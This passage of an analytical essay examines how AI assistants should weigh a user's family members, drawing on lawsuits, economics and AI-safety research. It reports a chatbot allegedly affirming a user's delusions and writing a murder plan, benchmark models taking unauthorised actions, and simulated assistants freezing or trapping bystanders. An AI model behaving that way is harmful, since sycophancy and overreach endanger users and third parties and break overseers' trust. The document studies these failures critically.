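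There appears to be no ruling yet on whether ChatGPT contributed to Adams's death. In February 2026 a judge grouped the case with 11 other suits against OpenAI, although the bank that represents the estate objected. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also paused all 12 suits until the group had a trial judge. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that lawyers for other families expected four new suits to join the group in October. Families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

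Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause that suit because of the state case, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. Hagens Berman, the estate's law firm, lists the suit as active and now before a different judge. The April ruling did not decide who was at fault, but part of its reasoning matters for non-users. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes Seeborg's view that whether the chatbot encouraged harm to others in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged the self-harm that killed her son. OpenAI's knowledge of the risk to a user may also differ from its knowledge of the risk to the user's mother. A company could therefore have met its obligations to only one of them.

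Other suits raise similar questions:

- Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports on a woman who sued because her ex-boyfriend had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. In April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing in May. This was a temporary order and not a finding that her claims were true.
- Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive, then wrote her a plan for murdering him.
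- In a Florida case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

OpenAI's argument in Florida is essentially about whether something like the *Tarasoff* duty applies to it. The Adams estate's main claim doesn't depend on such a duty. A developer can stop its chatbot from telling a paranoid man that his mother is poisoning him, and doing so doesn't require contacting her or the police, so the problem of a thousand false alarms mostly doesn't arise.

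The Adams case also involves no real conflict between loyalty to the user and protection of a relative. If the allegations are true, the chatbot's agreement was disastrous for Soelberg as well. A loyal friend would have told him that his mother wasn't poisoning him and tried to get him to a doctor. The alleged failure was sycophancy, and fixing it would have helped them both. In the overtime case, by contrast, the parent does better under A than under B, however honest the AI is.

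### How much to leave to parents

Parents have good reasons to resent an assistant that second-guesses them. They know their child, and they know things about the family that nobody would think to type, such as how good the grandmother upstairs is at putting the child to bed. They also live with the consequences of a bad decision. Families disagree about what a good childhood is. Some think a child should have a parent at home every evening, and others think it matters more that he sees his parents work hard and that they can afford a house in a safer area. A society that lets people raise children according to their own values has to accept many choices that outsiders wouldn't make.

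Paediatric ethics has a well-developed version of this view. Doctors sometimes have to decide whether to ask the state to overrule parents who refuse treatment for their child. In *Parental refusals of medical treatment* (2004), Douglas Diekema argued that doctors shouldn't do this merely because the refusal isn't in the child's best interests. Parents make choices every day that aren't the best for a particular child, because they have other children, jobs and limited money. If that were enough to justify intervention, the state could intervene in any family.

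Diekema proposed a harm threshold instead. The state should step in only if the parents' decision puts the child at significant risk of serious and imminent harm. The intervention must be necessary and known to work, its benefits to the child must outweigh its burdens, and there must be no alternative that is more acceptable to the parents. The state should also be able to apply the same intervention to all similar cases, and most parents should agree that it is reasonable.

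Full overtime falls well short of this threshold. The child is two points worse off than if the assistant did nothing, the damage builds up slowly, and the parent can drop shifts at any time. Mentioning the child's evenings would also be a gentler alternative to refusing. On Diekema's test, an assistant would be overreaching if it refused, for the child's sake, to book lawful overtime.

But Diekema's threshold is for *overruling* parents. Paediatricians don't need evidence of serious harm to tell parents not to smoke in the car or to ask how much a toddler sleeps, and the parents can ignore them. An assistant that raises a concern and then follows the parent's decision is doing something similar. The threshold is therefore a good guide to when an assistant should refuse, but not to when it should raise a concern.

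An assistant can affect far more families than a paediatrician can, though. A doctor with strong opinions about working parents affects the families in one practice, who can find another doctor, while a company that builds the same opinions into an assistant affects millions of homes at once. Gabriel and colleagues expect people to use assistants to make long-term plans and even choose life goals, which would make those opinions more influential.

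Developers' opinions about family life could easily be systematically wrong. People who design AI systems tend to be well paid and to work during the day. If they assume that evening work is bad for children, their assistant will discourage nurses, cleaners and single parents from taking hours they badly need. It will probably sound reasonable and caring, which will make the bias hard to notice. This risk is probably the best reason for developers to be modest about family advice, even if their assumptions are correct for most families.

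However, a company can't avoid having a policy. An assistant that responds to every vague request for evening work with as many shifts as possible also pushes millions of families toward more evening work. A developer who worries about imposing values on parents should prefer the default that leaves parents the most choice, which is often to ask a question. The assistant can ask "Are there any evenings you want to keep free?" without assuming that the user has a spouse or that work is bad for children. The question takes a few seconds to answer, and a parent who has already thought about it can say no.

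The case for parental discretion is also much stronger when the parent has used it. If a parent has compared full overtime with half, talked to their spouse and decided that the family needs the money, they have made the kind of judgment that outsiders should respect, and the assistant should book the shifts. But a parent who typed one line on the bus home may not have considered the child at all, and the assistant can ask about the child's evenings without taking the decision away from them.

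## Relying on the user's own care for the family

Parents who ask for a year of evening work are usually thinking of their families too, and may want the money for a bigger flat or a family holiday. Perhaps an assistant needs to consider only its user, then, because a loving parent already wants what is good for the family. If the assistant finds out what such a parent wants and does it well, the spouse and child also benefit, and no developer has to decide what a good childhood looks like.

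Relying on the user's own care is the least intrusive way to take dependents into account, and it is probably good enough for many families. But it protects the family only as far as the user cares about them and knows how they are doing.

### How much the parent cares

Let *u*, *s* and *c* stand for the wellbeing of the user, the spouse and the child under a given plan. A simple way to write the user's preferences, *U*, is:

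U = u + α(s + c)

The *care weight* α is how much the user values a point of a dependent's wellbeing relative to a point of their own. A parent with α = 0 gives no weight to the family's wellbeing, and a parent with α = 1 values the spouse's and child's wellbeing as much as their own. At α = 0.5, the parent would give up one point of their own wellbeing if the family gained more than two.

The table shows how three parents with different care weights would score the four plans.

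| Plan | U | α = 0.2 | α = 0.6 | α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: full overtime | 10 + 5α | **11** | 13 | 20 |
| B: half the overtime | 8 + 10α | 10 | **14** | 28 |
| C: a few evenings, more time at home | 5 + 12α | 7.4 | 12.2 | **29** |
| D: the assistant does nothing | 6 + 9α | 7.8 | 11.4 | 24 |

B ranks above A when α exceeds 0.4, and C ranks above B when α exceeds 1.5. Doing nothing (D) never ranks first, because B is at least as good as D for all three people. The 0.4 threshold matches the one found when the parent counted their own points M times, since an M of 2.5 is equivalent to counting everyone else's points at 0.4.

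The low threshold supports relying on the parent's care, because a parent who gives the family's points only half the weight of their own would still prefer B to full overtime. Choosing C requires much more care, because the spouse scores 6 under both B and C, and the parent would give up three of their own points to gain two for the child. Many parents would do that while a child was ill, but probably fewer would do it all year for a child who was already doing reasonably well.

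A parent with a generous care weight can still choose badly if they are wrong about the facts. Suppose α is 0.6, but the parent thinks full overtime would leave the spouse and child with seven points between them, when it would leave them with five. A then seems to score 14.2, just ahead of B's 14. This parent already cares enough about the family but needs to find out how tiring the spouse would find a year of bedtimes alone.

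### What a hurried request reveals

We can infer from a parent's request for full overtime that their care weight is below 0.4 only if the parent knew that half the overtime was possible and had thought about what each plan would do to the family.

A quick request can make α look too low. People type what they want the assistant to do, and few would mention that they love their son in a message about shifts. A sycophantic assistant can lower the expressed weight further by agreeing that the family will cope before the parent has thought about it.

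In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their "true" preferences, which are those they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for making a choice. The relevant α is the one the parent would endorse under those conditions. It is safer for the assistant to ask the parent than to guess, because an assistant that guesses can easily substitute its own opinion of how much a parent *should* care, and then book plan C in the parent's name.

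The assistant doesn't need to measure α precisely. With these four plans, it needs to know only whether the parent is above or below 0.4 and, if above, whether they are also above 1.5. Two questions are enough:

- "Full overtime would leave you almost no weekday evenings at home. Half would pay less but leave you some. Which would you prefer?"
- "Would you cut it to a few evenings a week, and earn less again, to have more time with your son?"

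Both questions mention the money as well as the evenings, so they don't push the parent towards one answer. Asking "How much does your son matter to you?" would be useless, because nearly every parent would say "more than anything", including those who would then choose full overtime.

The parent may still choose A. Perhaps they really do give their family's interests little weight, or perhaps they owe three months' rent and haven't mentioned it. The assistant can't tell which, but it can book the shifts without knowing. It could offer to ask again after a month, when the parent will know much more about how the family is coping.

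### Becker's generous head of the family

Even a selfish user can have reason to act in the family's interest if someone else in the family is generous, according to an argument that Gary Becker proposed in 1974 and called the Rotten Kid theorem. *The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 2005) explains the argument and why it often fails.

Becker imagined a household head who cares about everyone in the family and gives money to all the other members, who may be completely selfish. Their choices determine the family's total income, which the head then divides by topping up each person's own earnings. If everyone's share grows with the total, each selfish member does best by making the family as rich as possible.

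Let *a* be everyone's actions and *m(a)* the family's total income. After the head's gift, member *i* can consume *xᵢ(m(a))*. Because *xᵢ* rises with *m*, the actions that maximise the family's income also maximise member *i*'s consumption.

If wellbeing could be divided like money and someone always split the example family's total equally, each person would get 5 of the 15 points from full overtime (A) or 6 of the 18 from half the overtime (B). Even a parent who cared about nobody else would then choose B, because they could no longer keep the extra points A gives them.

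If real families worked like this, it would hardly matter whose assistant was making the plans. Becker suggested that the model also fits couples in which one partner earns much more, with the other partner as one of the "kids". If so, an assistant that served only the lower-earning partner would still choose whatever made the family richest.

The theorem needs strong assumptions, though. The head must be rich enough to give something to everyone and must divide the money after the others have acted. In the basic version, the other members also care only about how much they can consume. Bergstrom describes several realistic situations in which it fails:

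- People care about leisure. If free time makes money more enjoyable, a son may work too little because his idleness leads the head to give him more.
- People can spend now or later. Bruce and Waldman (1986), in *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma*, examined children who overspend early so that their parents will give them more later. A student might spend a year's allowance by March, and an assistant that served only the student might even recommend it.
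- Some choices are all-or-nothing, such as moving to another city or having a child. Bergstrom calls the failure here "dramatic".

He also gives the general condition under which the theorem holds, which is that each member's utility must have the form *A(a)xᵢ + Bᵢ(a)*. This means that people's actions may change how much good a pound does, but only by the same factor for everyone. Otherwise a selfish daughter might do something that makes the family poorer if it also makes a pound do more good for her than for her brother. *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) relaxes this condition somewhat, provided the head is willing to trade one child's wellbeing against another's.

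The theorem clearly doesn't apply to evening work. The parent can share the overtime pay but can't give the child an evening already spent at work. The parent and child therefore can't transfer the points in the table to each other as they could money, so full overtime leaves the parent with 10 and the child with 2.

The theorem also has less to do with children's interests than it may seem, because "the family's interest" here means the head's view of it. If the head barely cares about the youngest child, everyone else, acting selfishly, may end up carrying out a plan that neglects him.

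### Does it matter who gets the money?

If a family acts like one person, its spending should depend on its total income and not on who receives it. Economists call this *income pooling*. Income pooling is hard to test by comparing families, because couples in which the wife earns more differ from other couples in many ways. Changes in government benefits are a better test, since they can move money from one partner to the other without the couple choosing it.

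The best-known example comes from Britain, where until the late 1970s the government supported families with children partly through a tax allowance that usually raised the father's take-home pay. By 1979 it had replaced the allowance with a payment made directly to the mother. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997) found that families then spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. Clothing is a useful measure because one can usually tell whom it is for.

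*British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption* (Fisher, 2015) reports that the amount that moved between partners was about 6% of an average family's spending. Later estimates by Ward-Batts, which Fisher also reports, imply that spending on women's clothing rose by about 22% and spending on men's fell by 43%, which are surprisingly large changes for a transfer of that size.

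Researchers disagree about whether the child benefit caused the changes in clothing spending. Hotchkiss found in 2005 that childless couples, who received no child benefit, had changed their spending on adult clothing in a similar way. Ward-Batts then used records of individual households and found no similar shift among childless married couples. The dispute is partly about data, and the well-known result for women's and men's clothing is less certain than its fame suggests.

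Fisher studied a similar change from 2003, when Britain began paying a new child tax credit to the partner who was the main carer, usually the mother. In a sample of 3,757 couples with children, he compared low-income couples, whom the change affected most, with middle-income couples before and after it. This time there was no clear effect on clothing, but low-income couples spent more on toys and about 34% less on gambling. The strongest effects were on things the whole family uses. Spending rose on home improvements and, among the most affected couples, fell on holidays.

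Fisher suggests that a husband who thinks the marriage might end prefers a holiday, which he can enjoy now, to a new kitchen, which he might have to leave behind. If so, partners disagree about more than how much to spend on the children. It is also unclear whether a new kitchen or a holiday is better for a child.

*Who Benefits from Child Benefit?* (Blow, Walker and Zhu, 2007) gives more support to relying on parents. It examines British spending from 1980 to 2000, after the payment had moved to mothers. When child benefit changed unexpectedly, parents mostly adjusted what they spent on themselves, especially on alcohol. Blow and colleagues argue that this is because parents already protect their children from changes in income, so a surprise increase leaves more for the adults and a surprise cut reduces what the adults spend on themselves. Single parents behaved similarly, so bargaining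 between partners can't be the whole explanation.

This would fit parents who give a lot of weight to their children's interests. But parents can cut back on clothes and alcohol privately, and a parent who always makes sure a child has shoes may still be away every evening.

### Grandmothers' pensions and recent trials

Children's growth is a more direct measure of their wellbeing than what their parents buy. *Grandmothers and Granddaughters* (Duflo, 2003) studied how children's growth was affected when South Africa expanded its old-age pension to black South Africans in the early 1990s. In 1993, the pension was worth about twice the median income per person in rural areas, and more than a quarter of black children under five lived with someone who received it.

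Women could claim the pension at 60 and men at 65. Duflo compared children living with someone old enough to claim with children living with someone a few years too young. She adjusted for other differences between the households. A pension received by a woman raised girls' weight for their height by 1.19 standard deviations, enough to move a girl from the middle of the range to above roughly 88% of children. The effect on boys was not significant, and neither was the effect of pensions received by men.

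She then checked the result using height, which reflects nutrition over a child's whole life. If the pensions helped, the youngest children should have gained most, because they had lived with the extra money for a larger share of their lives. Girls gained an estimated 1.16 standard deviations in height, but again only when a woman received the pension.

The two methods gave similar answers, but both estimates are imprecise. For weight, the data are consistent with an effect of anywhere from about 0.4 to 2 standard deviations. The evidence that women's pensions did more for girls than men's did is also fairly weak: chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in nine (p = 0.11). A later analysis of South African families, *The effect of old age pensions on child deprivation*, followed the same people before and after they began receiving a pension. It found that women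 tended to favour girls and men boys, but the effect on children's weight for height depended on the statistical model.

Researchers have since run trials that randomly choose whether the mother or the father receives money. Akresh, de Walque and Kazianga's *Evidence from a randomized evaluation of the household welfare impacts* describes a two-year trial in rural Burkina Faso. Ringdal and Sjursen's *Cash transfers and children's wellbeing* reviews such trials in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Morocco and North Macedonia and reports that most found no difference in spending on children. In North Macedonia, women did spend more on food.

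Ringdal and Sjursen also ran an experiment with 190 Tanzanian couples who had a child in primary school. Either the mother or the father divided a sum worth more than a day's wage between the two parents and tutoring for the child. On average, mothers and fathers gave the child the same amount. But the child got more when the parent dividing the money was the one more willing to wait for a larger reward, perhaps because the benefits of education take years to arrive.

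*Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest summary, covering 115 studies of 72 programmes in low- and middle-income countries. Programmes that paid women had better results for children's weight for age but worse results for their height for age. Only six programmes randomly assigned whether men or women received the money, so other differences between the programmes may explain some of these results.

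Crosta and colleagues also looked at programmes that encouraged families to use the money for children, for instance by calling it a child grant. These had larger effects on food and total spending, but not on children's growth or school enrolment. An assistant that reminds a parent about the child does something loosely similar, so its reminder may change what the parent does without measurably affecting the child.

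### When only one parent has an assistant

The evidence gives some reason to doubt that families always act as one person, so making one member more powerful can change what the family does. An assistant could make its user more powerful by finding information, preparing arguments or arranging things before anyone else has had a say. The evidence doesn't support a simple rule like "give the assistant to the mother".

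Suppose both parents in the example have a care weight of 0.3, so each counts the other's wellbeing and the child's at 0.3. The user scores A at 11.5 and B at 11, and so prefers A, full overtime. The spouse scores A at 6.6 and B at 9.6, and so prefers B.

Suppose the couple decide together, with the user's preferences given a weight of θ and the spouse's given the rest. They then choose B unless θ is above 6/7, or about 86%. Because the user only slightly prefers A and the spouse strongly prefers B, almost any real discussion should lead them to B. But an assistant that books a year of shifts at the user's request alone effectively sets θ to 100%.

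The two parents here care equally, and neither is especially selfish. The result is full overtime because only one of them was asked. Raising the user's α would fix this, but so would a conversation with the spouse before the assistant books anything.

An assistant can also correct an imbalance. A wife whose husband has always handled the money might use one to understand the family's debts and then argue for a better plan. Nobody has shown which effect is more common. The benefit studies are only a rough guide because they involved cash, while an assistant mostly provides time and information.

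### Counting the child twice

A user's preferences already include the family's wellbeing. If a designer worries that users care too little and adds that wellbeing separately, the AI may count it twice.

Take a parent with α = 0.6, who prefers B. Adding up everyone's wellbeing equally also selects B, with 18 points. The parent and an impartial outsider agree. But suppose the designer starts with the parent's preferences, *U*, and adds *s* and *c* again:

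| Plan | Equal sum: u + s + c | Parent's preferences: U | U + s + c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: full overtime | 15 | 13 | 18 |
| B: half the overtime | **18** | **14** | 24 |
| C: a few evenings, more time at home | 17 | 12.2 | **24.2** |
| D: the assistant does nothing | 15 | 11.4 | 20.4 |

The assistant now chooses C, which was neither the parent's choice nor the result of the equal sum. The spouse and child each get a weight of 0.6 through the parent's concern and another 1 directly, for a total of 1.6. This is just above the threshold of 1.5 at which C wins.

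The result is also unfair to devoted parents. If a parent cares nothing for the family, adding *s* and *c* gives the family a weight of 1, and the assistant chooses B. This selfish parent gets 8 points, while the parent with α = 0.6 gets C and only 5 points because they love their family. Someone may have good reasons to give the child more weight, but they should do so deliberately, not by counting him twice.

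Double counting doesn't always change the decision. If all three family members cared about each other at 0.6, adding up their preferences would count everyone 2.2 times, and B would win again. The problem comes from uneven care, which is normal in families with a six-year-old because the parents think about the child's wellbeing far more than the child thinks about theirs.

### Should a parent's love count?

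The obvious remedy is to remove concern for other people from each person's preferences before adding them up. The assistant would then count *u*, *s* and *c* once each. Philosophers have debated this remedy mostly in connection with utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare.

Harsanyi argued in 1977 for leaving out malicious preferences, such as sadism and envy. He later wanted to exclude kind preferences about other people too, because someone with many well-wishers would otherwise count for more than someone with none. For example, if a mother gives her daughter's wellbeing a weight of 0.6 and her stepson's a weight of 0, an assistant that adds each child's wellbeing to her preferences would give the girl a total weight of 1.6 and the boy a weight of 1. The assistant would then give less attention to the child who already gets less at home.

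Malice is another reason for removal. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, points out that if we consider only how much satisfaction people get, we can't distinguish a starving man's satisfaction at being fed from his satisfaction at indulging his sadism. A user going through a bitter divorce may like a plan partly because it hurts the spouse, and it would be perverse to count the spouse's suffering as a benefit.

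Some definitions of welfare leave out what a person wants only for other people's sake. According to Voorhoeve, the philosopher Richard Arneson equates a person's welfare with the satisfaction of the preferences she would ideally have on her own behalf. A mother's hope that her son does well at school would then count towards her welfare only if she also wanted it for her own sake.

The separation is hard in that example because "I want to be a good father" is a wish about both oneself and a child. A father may also be happier because his son is happy, and that happiness is part of his own wellbeing, so it belongs in *u* even after we remove his concern for his son. Parents' concern isn't only about their own happiness, since they buy life insurance that they won't be alive to benefit from. But an assistant reading a few messages has little chance of separating a father's concern for his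 son from his own happiness.

Removing a parent's concern for their child from the calculation can also override a loving parent's choice. Suppose a parent with α = 2 asks for plan C, knowing that it leaves them three points worse off than B. An assistant that removes the parent's concern and weighs everyone equally would choose B, because its total is 18 and C's is 17. It would be telling the parent that they were giving up too much for their own child. Most people would find this intrusive, and the parent would be right to ignore it.

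Whether an assistant should set aside a parent's concern for the family when weighing the parent's interests depends on whether it counts the family's interests separately. If it does, it should start from the parent's own wellbeing, because including the concern would count the spouse and child twice. If it works only from what the parent wants, it should keep the concern, because the family counts in no other way. Without it, the assistant would consider only the parent's own wellbeing and book full overtime for even the most devoted parent.

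## Setting limits on harm to dependents

An assistant that relies on the user's concern for the family to protect dependents will book full overtime (A) for a parent who has little. A limit would prevent this. The assistant still looks for the best plan for the user, but it rules out any plan that would leave a dependent below a set minimum, however much the user would gain.

More exactly, it picks the user's favourite among the plans in which every dependent *i* has

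*dᵢ* ≥ *bᵢ* − *t*

where *dᵢ* is that person's wellbeing under the plan, *bᵢ* is the *baseline* against which we measure harm, and *t* is the loss that the limit tolerates.

Suppose the baseline is what happens if the assistant does nothing (D), and the limit allows no loss. The spouse must then have at least 5 points and the child at least 4. Full overtime gives them 3 and 2, so the assistant can't choose it. The other three plans meet the limit, and half the overtime (B) is the best of them for the parent.

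One advantage of a limit is that the assistant only has to judge whether the child is worse off than he would otherwise have been, without comparing one person's wellbeing with another's.

A limit also doesn't affect devoted parents. Only parents with a care weight (α) below 0.4 prefer A to B, so only they lose anything. A parent with α = 2 still gets a few evenings of work and more time at home (C).

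But the limit has no further effect once everyone is above the line. Suppose a fifth plan gave the parent 7.9 points and the spouse and child 6 each. For a parent with α = 0, the assistant would still choose B, which gives the parent 0.1 points more than the fifth plan and the child 2 points fewer.

### Worse off than what?

The baseline determines the result. The table shows what an assistant would do for a parent with a low care weight under four versions of the limit.

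| Limit | Plans it allows | Assistant's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody worse off than if the assistant did nothing | B, C, D | B |
| Nobody more than two points worse off than that | A, B, C, D | A |
| Nobody worse off than if the parent booked full overtime by phone | A, B, C, D | A |
| The child has at least 5 points | C | C |

The version with the phone call may accurately describe the difference the assistant made. If the parent was going to phone the shift manager anyway, booking the shifts leaves the family no worse off. But this version is useless as a limit, because it allows whatever the user was already going to do.

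The floor of 5 has the opposite problem. It rules out D as well, so even doing nothing breaks the rule. The parent scores 5 under C and 6 without the assistant, so the parent would do better to close the app. If the parent then books full overtime by phone, the child ends up with 2 points, whereas a lower floor would have given him 4.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, count an action as harming someone if the person ends up below a default level of wellbeing and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one. In their example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, but he had no reason to expect them, so Batman has only failed to benefit him. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs at the start of every season, he would have a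 reasonable complaint.

On this account, whether B harms the child depends on his default, which is what he is entitled to expect. He gets 4 points under B and could have had 6 under C. If his default is 4, the parent has failed to make him better off but hasn't harmed him. If his father has put him to bed nearly every night, he might be entitled to more, and then B does harm him. Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people will disagree about defaults and consider this flexibility a strength. The account seems right about how people argue about harm, but it doesn't tell a developer where to set the limit.

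They also point out that we needn't judge a child's wellbeing by the child's own view of it. When a parent refuses a child ice cream, we might use the parent's view of what is good for the child. This is sensible for ice cream, but it is risky when the parent is deciding whether to work overtime, because the parent is the one who wants the overtime.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares the outcome with that of a default *action* instead of a default level. Suppose a patient dies without treatment. A doctor whose guidelines required treatment has harmed the patient, because the doctor's default was to treat, but a passer-by with no duty of care has not. If parents bear most of the responsibility for a child, as Goodin's argument suggests, the parent is more like the doctor and the assistant is more like the passer-by. This supports D as the *assistant's* baseline,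 even if the parent ought to aim higher.

Measuring harm against a default action can also hide harm. Beckers and colleagues object that if a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction, this definition implies that the doctor harmed nobody, because following the guidelines was the default. Richens and colleagues would compare that outcome with no treatment, which gives the sensible answer, but only because it is the right comparison. If a company treated its assistant's normal behaviour as the default, the assistant could book every available shift for every user without any resulting harm to children counting as harm under the company's definition.

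Doing nothing is a good baseline for measuring harm only while the family can manage without the assistant. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Suppose an assistant has reminded a grandmother to take her heart pills every day for a year, and she now depends on it. Compared with no reminders, reminding her every other day would count as a benefit, even though she could miss her pills on the days between.

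A limit at D is also much stricter than Diekema's threshold for overruling parents, so it is a poor reason to refuse an explicit request for full overtime. The limit is easier to defend as a rule for vague requests, or as a point where the assistant must stop and ask.

### Earlier work on side effects

AI safety researchers worked on a similar problem before today's assistants existed, though mostly to protect objects. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly will knock over a vase in its way. Researchers usually dealt with this by subtracting a penalty proportional to how far the robot's actions moved the world from a baseline.

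Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, preferred a penalty to a strict rule because a rule against anything irreversible would stop a robot from breaking eggs to make an omelette. A limit that tolerates no loss to the user's family would be just as rigid. It would prevent an AI from helping a parent book a dentist appointment on a Saturday morning, because the appointment takes an hour away from the child.

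The drawback of a penalty is that a large enough gain outweighs it. Suppose the assistant subtracts *k* points for each point that the spouse or child falls below D. Under full overtime (A), they fall a total of four points below D, so A scores 10 − 4*k* and B scores 8. The assistant therefore chooses B if *k* is above 0.5. If the overtime paid enough to make A worth 20 points to the parent, *k* would have to be above 3. A limit excludes A in both cases.

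Much of this research was about baselines, and it found some strange incentives:

- If the baseline is how things were at the start, the AI may interfere with other people. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a hungry person can't eat it, because eating is irreversible. An assistant with this baseline might discourage a grown-up daughter from moving out.
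- If the baseline is a world in which the AI never acted, it may undo its own good work. An AI that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without it.
- If the AI compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, both problems go away in these simulations, but it can miss effects that take time to appear unless it also looks ahead.

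The two best-known penalties measure different things. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability penalises an AI for making possible future situations harder to reach. Attainable utility preservation, from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), penalises it for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. In a small simulated world, five random goals were enough for this penalty to work.

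Neither penalty measures how another person's life goes. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) came closer by including others' future prospects in the AI's reward. One version lowers the reward when those prospects fall below their starting level but doesn't raise it when they improve. This is much like a soft version of the limit.

Tests of current assistants mostly check whether the assistant exceeds what the user authorised, rather than whether it harms dependents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model did something the user hadn't authorised, such as replying to the wrong email. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. When a request was ambiguous, the models acted without asking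 38.8% of the time, although they had been instructed to ask.

Newer models have since replaced several of these. More importantly for families, the test measures what the *user* authorised. If a parent writes "full overtime, every evening", the assistant can book all of it without causing damage as the test defines it. The test would protect the family a little if the parent asked only for "a year of evening work", because the assistant should then ask before booking anything.

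### When help for a user takes influence from a bystander

The most direct evidence that helping one person can harm another comes from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025). In its simulations, an assistant helps one user while a bystander tries to do something else nearby.

They measure harm as a loss of *empowerment*, which is how much a person's own actions influence what happens next. In a situation *s*, a person's empowerment over the next *H* steps is

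*E(s)* = *I*(actions over *H* steps; situation after *H* steps | *s*)

The *I* stands for *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Suppose a woman in a corridor is equally likely to try any of four doors, and each opens into a different room. Knowing which door she tries tells you exactly where she will be, so she has 2 bits of empowerment. If someone locks all four doors, she stays in the corridor whichever one she tries, so she has 0 bits.

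Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's empowerment over a whole run of the simulation, giving later moments slightly less weight. They do this once with the trained assistant and once with a *reference assistant* as the baseline. The bystander's disempowerment is the reference total minus the total with the trained assistant, so a positive number means the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

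The paper also proves a theorem about when this must happen. It concerns "trade-off" actions, which increase the user's empowerment and reduce the bystander's by at least a certain amount, compared with the reference assistant. If the trained assistant takes these actions more often than the reference assistant does, the bystander is worse off overall whenever the resulting losses exceed any gains from the assistant's other effects. For example, ten extra trade-offs that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.3 cause a total loss of at least 3, which outweighs gains of up to 2.

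This is little more than a tally, and it doesn't predict how often a real assistant would make such trade-offs. But it shows that harm can build up without anyone intending it, if an assistant repeatedly favours its user even slightly.

To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built small worlds on 5×5 grids with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal, which reappears somewhere else when they reach it. Neither of them can pass through boxes, but the assistant can move the boxes. The assistant learns by trial and error to help the user, and the bystander's empowerment never affects its training.

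The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four capability levels, and trained assistants with two objectives. An assistant with the *empowerment* objective tries to increase the user's influence without knowing the user's goal. An assistant with the *goal inference* objective works out where the user is going and helps them get there. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

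| What the assistant can do | Empowerment objective | Goal inference objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made no significant difference for the two weaker assistants. For the most capable one, the figure was 27% with one objective and 96% with the other. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal inference assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference with the user's route, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The other assistant assumes the bystander will move at random when it estimates the user's influence. Its estimate already allows for those movements, so it has less reason to stop them.

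Giving the assistant more power didn't always make things worse. With the empowerment objective, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way.

The bystanders lost influence in several ways. One assistant that could only push boxes stayed on the bystander's goal. Another built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time, but it learned to leave the bystander there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

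Yang and colleagues describe this as disempowerment by omission. However, their reference assistant acts at random, so it will sometimes move a box and free the bystander by accident. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the trained one would probably have taken nothing from the trapped bystander. As with the overtime, whether the behaviour counts as harm depends on the baseline.

The percentages don't measure how often real assistants harm families. The procedure for generating layouts puts the user in a confined space next to boxes, so that the assistant has something to do. The figures also show how often bystanders lost influence, not how much. And the simulated bystander never complains or changes tactics, whereas a real spouse who kept losing evenings would presumably object.

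Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used a separate set of 110 layouts. The ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and had no significant effect in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward.

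That objective gives the bystander a weight. A limit would instead let the assistant help the user as much as possible, provided the bystander kept at least as much empowerment as it would have with the reference assistant. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, but it would be easy to test, since training an assistant in one layout took them about three minutes on a single graphics card.

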